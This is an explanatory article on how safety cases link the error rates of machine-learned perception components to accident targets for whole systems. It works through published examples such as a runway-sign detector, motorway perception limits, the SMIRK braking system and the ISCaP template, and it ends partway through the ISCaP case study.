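# From component error rates to system safety: how safety arguments connect the two

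## What is the gap between a component's error rate and a system's safety?

Cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices increasingly contain components that engineers have trained on examples instead of programming by rule. A typical example is a camera-based pedestrian detector, which its developers test on recorded images to produce a score, such as the share of pedestrians it found. The people who decide whether the car may go on the road want to know how often it will hurt someone. Estimating that from the detector's score takes an argument that depends on facts about the road, the traffic and the rest of the car, which tests of the detector don't include.

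### Safety cases

In many regulated industries, that argument goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for driving on motorways in daylight doesn't cover driving on city streets at night. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

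The claim that a system is adequately safe is too vague for any test result to support or refute. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits it into sub-claims, and splits those again, until the lowest-level claims are narrow enough for evidence to settle. For an automatic braking system, the first split might produce claims about the brakes, the planning software and the detector.

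Engineers usually draw the result as a tree. Bloomfield and colleagues use a notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence. Researchers at the University of York developed the other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, in the 1990s. It shows claims as "goals", the splitting steps as "strategies" and the evidence as "solutions", with further boxes for context and assumptions.

A tree can look tidy even when its steps are invalid. One that rests "the car is safe" directly on "the detector scored 90%" can look as tidy as one that justifies the connection. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, follow the computer scientist John Rushby in arguing that every step inside the tree should be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. Generalising from test results should happen only at the bottom.

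### What the scores measure

Take an invented detector and an invented test on 10,000 images, 500 of which contain a pedestrian.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the image | 450 | 50 |
| No pedestrian in the image | 150 | 9,350 |

The 50 misses are false negatives and the 150 false alarms are false positives. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found, 450 out of 500, or 90%. The false negative rate is the remaining 10%. Precision is the share of reports that were right, 450 out of 600, or 75%.

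Plain accuracy, the share of all images with a right answer, is 98% here, but a detector that never reported anything would score 95%. Bloomfield and colleagues give a more extreme example in which the thing to find appears in 1% of cases, so always answering "no" is 99% accurate.

Increasing recall also usually reduces precision. Most detectors assign a confidence value to each detection, and developers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. At a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but usually raises more false alarms. A safety case's claim about the detector therefore has to refer to a specific threshold.

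### Per frame, per person, per hour

Suppose the same detector runs in a car for 100 hours of city driving, processing ten images (frames) a second. If the car passes 10,000 pedestrians and each is in view for three seconds, the detector has 300,000 chances to detect a pedestrian.

| Unit | What happened in 100 hours | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per frame | 30,000 of 300,000 chances missed | 10% |
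| Per object | 20 of 10,000 pedestrians never detected | 0.2% |
| Per encounter | 50 of 10,000 pedestrians detected too late to stop for, or never | 0.5% |
| Per hour | 50 late or absent detections in 100 hours | 0.5 an hour |

All four rows describe one detector on one drive, but the top row isn't enough to calculate the other three. The 30,000 missed frames could have been spread evenly, three per pedestrian, so that the detector missed no one entirely, or they could have included every frame of 1,000 pedestrians. A per-frame miss rate of 10% is therefore compatible with any per-object miss rate from zero to 10%.

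*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges the same weakness in its model of how perception errors cause crashes. One miss that lasts 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames each are very different events on the road, but over 1,000 frames both give an error rate of 0.5.

A safety goal usually sets a ceiling on expected harm per unit of distance or time, according to Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, so strictly it doesn't limit any of the rows. In civil aviation, the ceiling for a failure with minor effects is one in a thousand per flight hour, according to Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Oboril and colleagues use human drivers as the benchmark, and calculate from German accident statistics that motorway drivers have one severe accident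 in about 130,000 hours.

The last row has the right denominator, but it counts late detections rather than collisions, and nearly all of the pedestrians in those fifty late detections stayed on the pavement. If one in a thousand of the pedestrians the car encounters steps out in front of it, there will be ten dangerous encounters in 100 hours. A detector that fails in 0.5% of encounters will then fail in a dangerous one about once every 2,000 hours. This estimate assumes that the detector does no worse on people in the road than on people beside it, and that assumption needs evidence.

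Units go wrong in print too. Oboril and colleagues found 17 frames with severe misses in 5,040 seconds of recording and give the rate as 12.1 errors per second. It is 12.1 per hour, a difference of a factor of 3,600. (The crash estimate they go on to compute fits the hourly figure.)

A single safety case can also measure errors in different units. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. False positives have a limit per image, since there is no sensible way to count all the places where a detector correctly reported nothing. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

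Meeting one of these limits does not guarantee meeting the others. Suppose a detector misses exactly 7% of the time at all these distances, and the misses are independent, so one miss does not change the chance of the next. The detector would meet the first requirement, but about 4% of five-image runs would contain two or more misses, so it would fail the last.

### Two claims with nothing between them

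Salay and colleagues illustrate the gap with two sample claims from the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. One, near the top of the safety case, is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other, near the bottom, is that YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Salay and colleagues object that there is no account of how the detector's performance affects the vehicle's crash rate.

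The example is even looser than it first appears. According to a footnote to the crash claim, conventional vehicles in the United States have about 2 crashes per million miles, so 89 would be a very poor record. The evidence listed beside the claim is a count of disengagements rather than crashes, 110 of them in 1.4 million miles. A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from the automation.

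Bloomfield and colleagues did not present these figures as a finished argument. They call the sample claims "rather speculative" and say they chose them to show the "disjoints" between the metrics a safety case needs and the ones developers usually supply. They also list several doubts that a safety case must answer, including that the metrics may not measure safety adequately.

Their templates do contain intermediate claims, such as that the car detects every red light from further away than its stopping distance. Such a claim comes much closer to linking error rates to safety, because it concerns a whole approach to a junction instead of a single image, but it still does not give a crash rate.

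The gap is partly historical. Pai explains that aviation engineers have long divided numerical safety targets among an aircraft's hardware parts only. For software, they deliberately avoided failure probabilities and relied on a rigorous development process, which was stricter where failure would have worse consequences. A trained detector is software with a measurable error rate, so it fits neither tradition. Pai found that current aviation guidance doesn't settle how to derive requirements for such a component from a safety target, or even which metrics those requirements should use.

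How much this matters is open to dispute. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) observe in *CUBICS* that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required in industry today. Safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. That reasoning can be sound, but if nothing connects the 87% to the top-level safety claim, nobody can say whether 80% would have been too low or whether reaching 95% would have been worthwhile.

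### What a link has to contain

To get from 87% of images to crashes per million miles, one would have to know how many lights the car meets and how many of them are red, how many images it takes on each approach, whether a map also tells it where the lights are, and what the cross traffic does when it fails to stop. The details change with the system, but any linking argument (the part of a safety case that joins a component claim to a system claim) needs much the same ingredients:

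1. Exposure, or how often the system meets a situation in which an error could cause harm. For a detector of debris on the road, this might be the number of obstacles per kilometre. It has to come from traffic statistics or driving records, since tests of the detector contain nothing about it.
2. Which errors are dangerous. Salay and colleagues point out that missing a vehicle close by may be hazardous, while missing one far away may be harmless. Oboril and colleagues count an error as relevant to safety only if it changes what the car decides to do, so that it brakes for nothing or fails to brake when it must.
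3. How errors combine over time. One missed frame rarely matters and a long run of them may be fatal, so somebody has to work out how long a run is too long.
4. What the rest of the system does with the output. Tracking software can carry a pedestrian's position across a few missed frames, and a second sensor may catch what the camera lost. A human driver may step in, or may not have time to.
5. How an error that gets past all this leads to harm. That depends on the speed of impact and on what other road users do. Oboril and colleagues treat a speed difference of more than 30 km/h as the point where injuries become severe.

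False positives need the same treatment as misses. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe, but a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, while they judged that the driver has no chance of counteracting ghost braking.

Measuring exposure and miss rate separately and then multiplying them can be misleading when both depend on the same conditions. Herd and colleagues distinguish a component's performance, a score such as recall, from its reliability, the probability that it behaves correctly in a given situation. A camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, and a single pooled rate can hide that difference. If dangerous encounters are also more common in the rain, multiplying average exposure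 by the average miss rate underestimates the risk.

### Working down and working up

The simplest published link between a component's error rate and a system's safety multiplies two numbers. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to stop for stationary obstacles. If there is fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and the car fails to detect an obstacle in time on fewer than one approach in 1,000, then it will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. They don't claim the example is realistic. For instance, they assume that ghost braking, where the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, is harmless.

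Engineers can do the same arithmetic in either direction. They can start from a target of one collision per 100,000 km, look up how common obstacles are, and conclude that they can tolerate the detector failing on one approach in 1,000. Or they can measure how often the detector fails and calculate the resulting collision rate. Salay and colleagues designed ISCaP, their template for a linking argument, so that developers could read it either way. Pai describes how aviation engineers use both directions on the same system. They divide the target among the parts, then check that the parts' failure probabilities add up to an acceptable total.

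Working down can produce a limit so strict that no affordable test could confirm it. Working up starts from whatever metric the developers already have, often a per-frame score, and may never produce a rate of harm. Even so, working up shows which situations contribute most to the risk, and so where better detection would help most.

Developers can also take component limits from published work. SMIRK's developers took their 93% accuracy requirement from a worked example in published guidance and used earlier research as the model for their 7% limit on misses. They checked the accuracy figure, first in a feasibility analysis and later in simulated system tests. But the top requirement in their safety case is that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. That requirement contains no rate, so they could not have derived the 7% limit from it.

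## How is a system-level target turned into a limit on one component's errors?

Engineers who want to derive a limit such as SMIRK's 7%, rather than borrow it, start with a number for the whole system, usually a tolerable rate of accidents or failures. They divide that number among the possible causes and keep subdividing until the component has a share. Then they convert that share from a rate of harmful events into something developers can measure on test data.

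Engineers usually divide the target using a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching out below. If any one of several failures can cause the event, the event's probability is very nearly the sum of theirs when they are small, so their limits must add up to no more than the target. If the event requires two independent failures at once, their probabilities multiply. Suppose an accident may happen on at most one flight in 10,000. If any of four failures could cause it alone, each might be limited to one flight in 40,000. If the accident requires a main system and its backup to fail independently on the same flight, each could be limited to one flight in 100.

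Engineers use rules of thumb to choose how large a share each of the four failures gets, because the arithmetic works equally well with equal or unequal shares.

### A runway-sign detector

Pai works through one example, from an aviation safety target down to a number of test images. The system in the example warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches an area it may not enter, marked by a "No Entry" sign. A neural network processes images from a forward-facing camera, and the system then applies a simple rule to a run of images to decide whether there is really a sign. Pai took the system and its risk figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The system can also brake the aircraft by itself, but Pai's limits cover only the warning.

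Pilots are supposed to see the signs for themselves, so a failed alert counts as a minor failure, which is limited to one in 1,000 flight hours (10⁻³ per hour). An average flight lasts four hours, so the limit is four failures in 1,000 flights. The detector's share for missed signs is a tenth of that, or four in 10,000 flights. Since an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, Pai halves the share to two in 10,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴). Pai describes this as a limit per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs gives a limit per sign. The two are the same if the aircraft meets one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back.

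The rest of the budget has to cover things like random hardware failures and a malfunction of the cockpit warning system. Ordinary software gets no share, as is usual in aviation, so putting the neural network into the tree with a failure probability, like a piece of hardware, departs from normal practice. Pai argues that although the network always gives the same answer to the same input, inputs arrive with some frequency in real use, so wrong answers have a frequency too.

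Pai also corrects the structure of the earlier tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alerting function. An alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is working, and with a trained detector that is the failure one would most expect.

The one-tenth share is less well supported. Pai kept it to ease comparison with the earlier study and notes that a different share would change the limits but not the method.

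### From missed signs to missed images

The detector has about a second to find the sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or roughly 15 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds Pai allows for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. The detector only has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. If it processes ten images a second, it can process twelve in that time, which is the number Pai uses.

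The system confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same chance *p* of a miss, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12

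C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the twelve images are the misses. For seven misses, there are 792 ways. With *p* at 0.124, the probability of exactly seven misses is 1.84 in 10,000, and eight or more misses add 0.17 in 10,000. The total of 2.0 in 10,000 equals the detector's whole share, so 0.124 is the highest miss rate per image that the target allows. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate, the system would fail on about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of that share.

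In Pai's terms, then, the detector needs a recall of 90% on images that contain a sign. A detector that misses one image in ten can be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000 because, with voting, a failure takes seven misses. The probability of a failure therefore grows with roughly the seventh power of the miss rate, and doubling the miss rate from 5% to 10% makes a failure about 100 times as likely. Conversely, if the safety target were 100 times stricter, the limit on the miss rate would only fall from 0.124 to about 0.06.

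All of this assumes that successive video images are independent, which Pai admits they are not. Pai argues that the formula only sets the requirement, which developers must verify on realistic, correlated images.

The choice of six images out of twelve matters as much as the target does. The binomial formula gives these probabilities of failing to confirm a sign:

| Miss rate per image | At least 5 of 12 needed | At least 6 of 12 needed | At least 7 of 12 needed |
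|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.124 | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 580 |
| 0.19 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 66 |

The budget is one in 5,000, so changing the rule by one image can make the same detector pass or fail. Pai considers rules from five to seven images and picks six without deriving that number. If missed signs were the only concern, the best rule would be to confirm a sign whenever one image shows it, and a detector that missed the sign in 49% of images would be good enough. False alarms make that a bad rule, but Pai's analysis excludes them by assuming that nothing in the scene could pass for a "No Entry" sign. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

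Dmitriev and colleagues had set a considerably looser limit for nearly the same system. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and counted a sign as confirmed if it was detected in at least five of twelve images. They used the Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events, while acknowledging that the binomial is more precise. Under their five-image rule, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 in 10,000 at a miss rate of 0.19. That is twice the limit of two in 10,000 and happens to equal the detector's share for a whole flight, before it is halved for two signs. To stay within two in 10,000, the five-image rule would need a miss rate of about 0.17 or less. So most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the confirmation rule, and less from the mathematics.

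### How many test images?

A requirement of 0.1 is only useful if testing can show whether the detector meets it. Pai's true limit is 0.124 and the limit in testing is 0.1, so a test can understate the detector's errors by up to 0.024 without passing a detector that exceeds the true limit. Pai uses half of that gap, 0.012, as the tolerance.

The number of images then comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far an average over a sample is likely to stray from the true average. For a tolerance ε, and a probability of at most δ that the error exceeds it, the number of independent samples must be at least

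*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ at one in 1,000. With ε at 0.012, the natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.601 and twice the squared tolerance is 0.000288. Dividing the first by the second and rounding up gives 26,393 images. Every image has to contain a sign, since a miss is only possible where there is one. The images also have to be independent and representative of real use, so the twelve images from a single approach wouldn't count as twelve independent images.

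This figure is sensitive to choices that have little to do with safety. Using the whole gap of 0.024 as the tolerance would cut the requirement to about 6,600 images. Keeping the tolerance at half the gap but setting the test limit at 0.12 instead of 0.1 would raise it to about 950,000. Pai chose one in 1,000 for δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but δ is the chance of a misleading test, whereas the objective is a rate of failed alerts. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need roughly 7,000 images for a miss rate near 0.1.

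One of Pai's requirements fits poorly with the others. It limits the share of missed images in any run of twelve to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so it allows at most two misses. But a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11% of runs, even if the images were independent, and the confirmation rule tolerates six. A detector that met the main requirement could therefore often break this one without endangering anybody.

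### One severe miss in 200,000 hours

Cars have no equivalent of aviation's fixed ceilings, so automotive derivations tend to start from human drivers' accident rates. Oboril and colleagues want an automated car to be 10 to 100 times safer than a human driver. They put the human rate at roughly one severe accident every 100,000 hours, so their target is one collision every 1 million to 10 million hours.

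Like the stationary-obstacle example, the model multiplies an error rate by an exposure instead of using a fault tree with many branches. The exposure here is the probability that the car is in a situation where a perception error would cause a collision. Dividing the target by that probability gives the permissible error rate.

They estimated the probability from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, which covers 150 hours. A situation counts as dangerous if the car ahead is close and braking, or if it is slower and the car behind could reach it within five seconds. The share of time spent in such situations varies with speed:

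| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All speeds | | | 19.9% |

Oboril and colleagues print the total as 0.176, which is the figure for the middle speed range, but their results fit the correct 19.9%. For one collision in a million hours, the car may have at most 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses an hour, or one in 200,000 hours. (Their introduction gives the limit as "below 10⁻⁵", but at 10⁻⁵ the car would have a collision about every 500,000 hours.)

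Exposure accounts for only a factor of five here, so perception must provide nearly all of the risk reduction. To illustrate the model, Oboril and colleagues also tested an academic detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. This was the detector with the 12.1 severe misses an hour, more than two million times the limit. They expect a commercial car with several kinds of sensor to do much better. The detector's recall was around 90%, which would meet Pai's requirement for the sign detector but falls far short here. Pai's system backs up a pilot and gets, at least in theory, twelve independent tries at each sign, while Oboril and colleagues treat every missed frame as another chance of a serious collision.

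The limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ rests on several assumptions. Perception errors must be independent of the traffic situation. The planning software must make no dangerous mistakes, which Oboril and colleagues justify by citing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. Missed objects get the entire budget, because in the motorway data a false alarm would have to last more than a second to do serious damage. The car only follows other vehicles in its lane, so the limit doesn't cover lane changes or city driving.

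Oboril and colleagues also assume that the miss rate doesn't depend on speed. They argue that this is reasonable as long as the sensors reach further than the safe following distance, even though faster cars need to detect objects further away and distant objects are harder to detect. They are more doubtful about their traffic data. The distribution of speeds was still changing noticeably with each recording they added, and an automated car may get into dangerous situations more or less often than the human drivers in the recordings.

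### Splitting the limit by distance and by sensor

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate limit on misses for each 25-metre band of distance. Under a single limit, missing a car 20 metres ahead would count the same as missing one 190 metres ahead. SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, is the branch of car safety that deals with systems that perform too poorly even though nothing is broken. The paper starts from an acceptable risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a figure calculated from American accident rates in an earlier doctoral thesis.

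In their general model, the risk from each kind of failure is the product of four probabilities: that the failure occurs, that it occurs in a dangerous situation, that nobody can then control the situation, and that serious harm follows. They call this a Bayesian model, but it only multiplies and adds conditional probabilities and does not update earlier estimates. The worked calculation uses the full 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ as the limit on the product of the first two probabilities, which amounts to assuming that every dangerous miss leads to serious harm.

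To find out which misses are dangerous, Yu and colleagues took pairs of vehicles from the HighD recordings and simulated a rear vehicle that obeys the RSS rules but fails to detect the vehicle in front for a set time. Their limits for one-second misses run from 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (about one in 200,000 hours) for vehicles within 25 metres to 1.56 × 10⁻³ per hour (about one in 640 hours) for vehicles between 175 and 200 metres away. Many sets of limits would add up to the same total risk, so they required the limits to loosen with distance and chose the set that needs the least test mileage to verify.

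Yu and colleagues make much the same assumptions as Oboril and colleagues. They assume that the planning software and the brakes add negligible risk, and that different kinds of failure never overlap. They regard the second assumption as the cautious choice because the risks of the different failures then add up. They criticise Oboril and colleagues for dealing only with misses, but their own calculation also leaves out false alarms, because they consider the risk of collision low when a car obeying the RSS rules reacts to one.

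Yu and colleagues deal separately with objects that the car detects in the wrong place. Under the RSS rules, a car at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h needs a gap of about 109 metres. If the vehicle ahead is closer than the car's sensors indicate, the car brakes too late and hits it. They accept a speed difference of up to 50 km/h at impact, from which they derive a maximum position error of 17 metres. With the 30 km/h threshold that Oboril and colleagues use, the same braking calculation would allow an error of only about 6 metres.

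The final step splits a limit for the whole perception system among its sensors. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players according to how much each contributes on average. Here the team is a tracking program that combines camera and lidar detections. Yu and colleagues gradually altered the detections, recorded how the tracker's errors changed, and fitted a linear model to the results. Lidar misses had nearly eight times as much influence on the tracker's misses as camera misses did.

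They then looked for the least demanding set of improvements that would bring the tracker's misses down to 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, the limit for vehicles 25 to 50 metres ahead. The resulting limits on misses were 9.67% for the camera and 3.49% for the lidar. The limits on false positives were much looser, at 74% for the camera and 68% for the lidar, because false positives hardly affected the tracker's misses, the only errors the budget covered. Passengers would find that many false alarms unacceptable.

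A more basic problem with this last step is that the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ is a rate per hour, while the tracker's miss rate is a share of frames. Yu and colleagues compare the two directly, both here and when they check the result. In 1,000 runs of 5,793 frames each, they count 65 runs with one missed frame and 12 with two. That makes 89 missed frames in 5.8 million, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame. They report 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that the tracker meets the limit, although both figures are larger than 5.87 × 10⁻⁶. At ten frames a second, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame is about one missed frame every two hours, or about 90,000 times the hourly limit. A single missed frame is admittedly much less serious than the one-second miss behind that limit, but the method has no way to convert one into the other. The mistake doesn't affect the limits by distance, which don't depend on this step, but it leaves the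 limits for the camera and the lidar with no valid connection to the accident rate.

### Limits chosen by judgement

Many published limits are not derived from an accident rate. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from a requirement without a number, that the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They then work out what the detector has to do for that to happen. SMIRK's developers adapted several of these detector requirements for their emergency braking system and added limits from other sources.

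| System | Limit | Justification given |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Identify pedestrians from 50 metres away | Comfortable braking distance at 60 km/h on a damp road |
| Crossing | Miss an object in no more than 1 frame in 5 | Limited computing power; the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| Crossing | Locate pedestrians to within 50 cm | Judged to be a sufficient safety margin |
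| SMIRK | Respond when a collision is less than 4 seconds away | Same value as in an earlier design; checked against braking distances |
| SMIRK | 93% accuracy within 80 metres | Example in published guidance; checked in simulation |
| SMIRK | Miss at most 7% within 50 metres; at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | Modelled on earlier research |
| SMIRK | Process at least 10 images a second | Reacting faster would barely shorten the braking distance |

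Some of these figures are close to being derived. The 50 metres is calculated from speed and braking, but the calculation is wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car loses 20 km/h each second, so from 60 km/h it stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time without braking. The error is on the safe side because it gives the car an extra 25 metres. The limit of one frame in five is supported by a plausible reason but no calculation, and the 50 cm is only stated to be enough.

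It is also hard to tell whether a detector meets these requirements. On a public set of pedestrian videos, the detector that Gauerhof and colleagues trained had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, and 47% for the smallest of them. The requirement to identify pedestrians from 50 metres doesn't include a tolerable miss rate, so there is no way to judge whether 29% is low enough. Gauerhof and colleagues also could not test the limit of one frame in five.

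Pai objects that this kind of work explains the choice of metrics and values but gives little indication of how they follow from safety objectives. That is fair, but Gauerhof and colleagues also used the requirements to examine the video collection, and found that it had no British pelican crossings, although the car was meant for British roads. It also had no running pedestrians and no fog, and most of the people in it were much closer than 50 metres. These gaps would matter just as much if the limit were one frame in four or one in ten.

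A limit justified for one system may not be justified for another. Gauerhof and colleagues based their limit of one frame in five partly on their camera's rate of 30 images a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies nearly the same limit to a system that processes ten images a second, so five frames last half a second. A car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h travels almost ten metres in that time. The limit may still be adequate, but the original reason for it no longer applies.

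People from the project's participating organisations, all active in automotive research and development, reviewed SMIRK's requirements, first individually against a checklist and then together. They added two requirements, that the detector should work regardless of a pedestrian's size or appearance. A review like this can find omissions and contradictions, but it can't show that 7% is low enough.

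The derived limits contain plenty of judgement too. In Pai's example, somebody had to choose the one-tenth share, the six images out of twelve and the margin below 0.124. But the derivation shows how the limit would change if an input were wrong. If a survey of airports found that aircraft meet four signs per flight instead of two, the detector's share per sign would halve, and the highest permissible miss rate would fall from 0.124 to about 0.11. SMIRK's developers could not work out how to adjust the 7% if a survey of country roads found twice as many pedestrians as they had expected.

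## How are missed detections traced to crashes?

The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), by Salay and colleagues, is a template for tracing a perception component's measured errors through the rest of the car to find which ones end in a collision. Perception components turn camera images or lidar scans into a list of the objects around the car.

The top claim in the template is an upper limit on the probability that, in a randomly chosen frame, the car is crashing because of the component's earlier errors. This probability is per frame, so it has to be converted to a rate per hour or mile before it can be compared with accident statistics. The limit holds only if every other part of the car works as designed.

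### Dangerous situations and dangerous sequences

Nobody could test that claim directly, because it covers every crash that a perception error might cause. ISCaP splits the claim by situation, using the hazard analysis that developers already do for the whole car. One situation is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If it sets off when an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop, the two collide.

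Some hazards, such as those caused by brake failure, have nothing to do with perception. For each hazard that perception errors could cause, developers work out which sequences of errors would make the car behave dangerously in that way. In the left turn, the detector might miss the oncoming vehicle for several frames, or keep misjudging its position so that the car miscalculates the vehicle's speed. Salay and colleagues call such a set of sequences a misperception pattern.

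The risk from one situation is the product of three numbers:

- Exposure is how often the car gets into the situation.
- The misperception rate is the probability that the pattern occurs while the car is in it.
- The crash rate is the probability that the situation then ends in a crash.

The limit for the component is the sum of these products over all the situations, plus a residual for situations that nobody foresaw:

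P(crash) ≤ residual + Σ (exposure × misperception rate × crash rate)

The three numbers don't have to be independent, because each is conditional on the ones before it. If a detector does worse in left turns than elsewhere, the misperception rate for left turns already includes that. The situations must not overlap, or the sum would count some crashes twice. Developers therefore treat any overlap between two situations as a separate situation.

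Developers also have to show that the pattern is complete: perception errors can't cause a crash in this situation unless the pattern occurs. The calculation leaves out real crashes if the pattern is too narrow. A pattern that is too broad includes some harmless sequences, which makes the limit higher than necessary. This is inconvenient but safe, so developers can choose a broad pattern that is easy to describe, and even set the crash rate to 1, as long as the total stays acceptable.

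### Down to single frames

The misperception rate is hard to measure directly, because a reasonably good detector rarely produces a whole dangerous sequence. ISCaP therefore breaks the rate down by what Salay and colleagues call perception-only conditions, which affect what the sensors pick up but not how the car drives. They include lighting, the colour of other vehicles and how crowded the scene is. The overall misperception rate is the average of the rates under each condition, weighted by how common each condition is.

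Some conditions are more common in particular situations. Rain reduces visibility and also makes roads slippery, so it is more common than usual in situations that involve a slippery road. Lighting probably has little to do with whether a car is crossing an intersection, so developers can reuse one figure for how common a lighting condition is across many situations.

The last step goes from sequences to individual frames, which developers can test. It needs a formula, called the linking expression, that gives the probability of the whole pattern from the error rate per frame. The formula may differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, whereas a car whose reflective surface causes errors will keep causing them while it is in view.

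The per-frame error rate is what they call a risk-aware performance metric. For a given situation and condition, it is the share of test frames in which the detector makes an error that belongs to a dangerous pattern:

*m* = frames with a dangerous error ÷ all test frames for that situation and condition

The paper's formula mistakenly has the sign for "is not a member of" instead of "is a member of", so as written it gives the share of frames without a dangerous error. The numbers in the case study follow the intended definition.

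Unlike recall, which counts every missed object equally, this metric counts only errors that matter in the situation. When a car is approaching a stopped vehicle, the only error that counts is missing the vehicle directly ahead. A detector that missed every pedestrian could still get a perfect score, so a safety case needs other situations, with their own metrics, to cover pedestrians.

### A stopped car ahead

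Salay and colleagues analyzed one situation, in which the car has to brake for a stopped car. They used PointPillars, the same lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues used. The test data came from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight and clear summer weather.

The car drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. It normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can reach 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. From top speed, normal braking takes about 5.5 seconds, so the detector gets at most 55 frames during the approach.

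If a car approaching a stopped car interrupts its braking, it has to brake harder afterwards, and beyond some point even emergency braking isn't enough. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest interruption that causes a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, and they assume that the approaching car accelerates as hard as it can while it isn't braking.

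A tracker between the detector and the brakes keeps a record of recently detected objects. It drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore takes 14 misses, nine for the tracker to drop the stopped car and five more to interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a collision. Salay and colleagues defined the dangerous pattern as 14 or more misses during the approach, whether or not they are consecutive.

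The detector was tested separately on crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because it was expected to miss more there. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error, taken from a 99% confidence interval, raised the rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.

| What the argument has to establish | Evidence that could support it | Used in the case study |
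|---|---|---|
| Crashes in unforeseen situations are rare | A hazard analysis checked against catalogues of crash types | Left open |
| There is no crash without the pattern | Fault trees; simulated crashes that all contain the pattern | At least 14 misses, from physics and simulation |
| Crash rate | Simulations with deliberately inserted misses | 1, by assumption |
| Exposure | Driving records | One stopped car every 500 metres, by assumption |
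| Share of each condition | Weather records, vehicle sales, recordings | Crowded scenes at most 4.3% |
| Error rate per frame | Test frames from the same situation and condition | 6.7% ordinary, 11.0% crowded |

For the linking expression, Salay and colleagues assumed that misses are independent and used the binomial formula, as Pai did for the runway signs:

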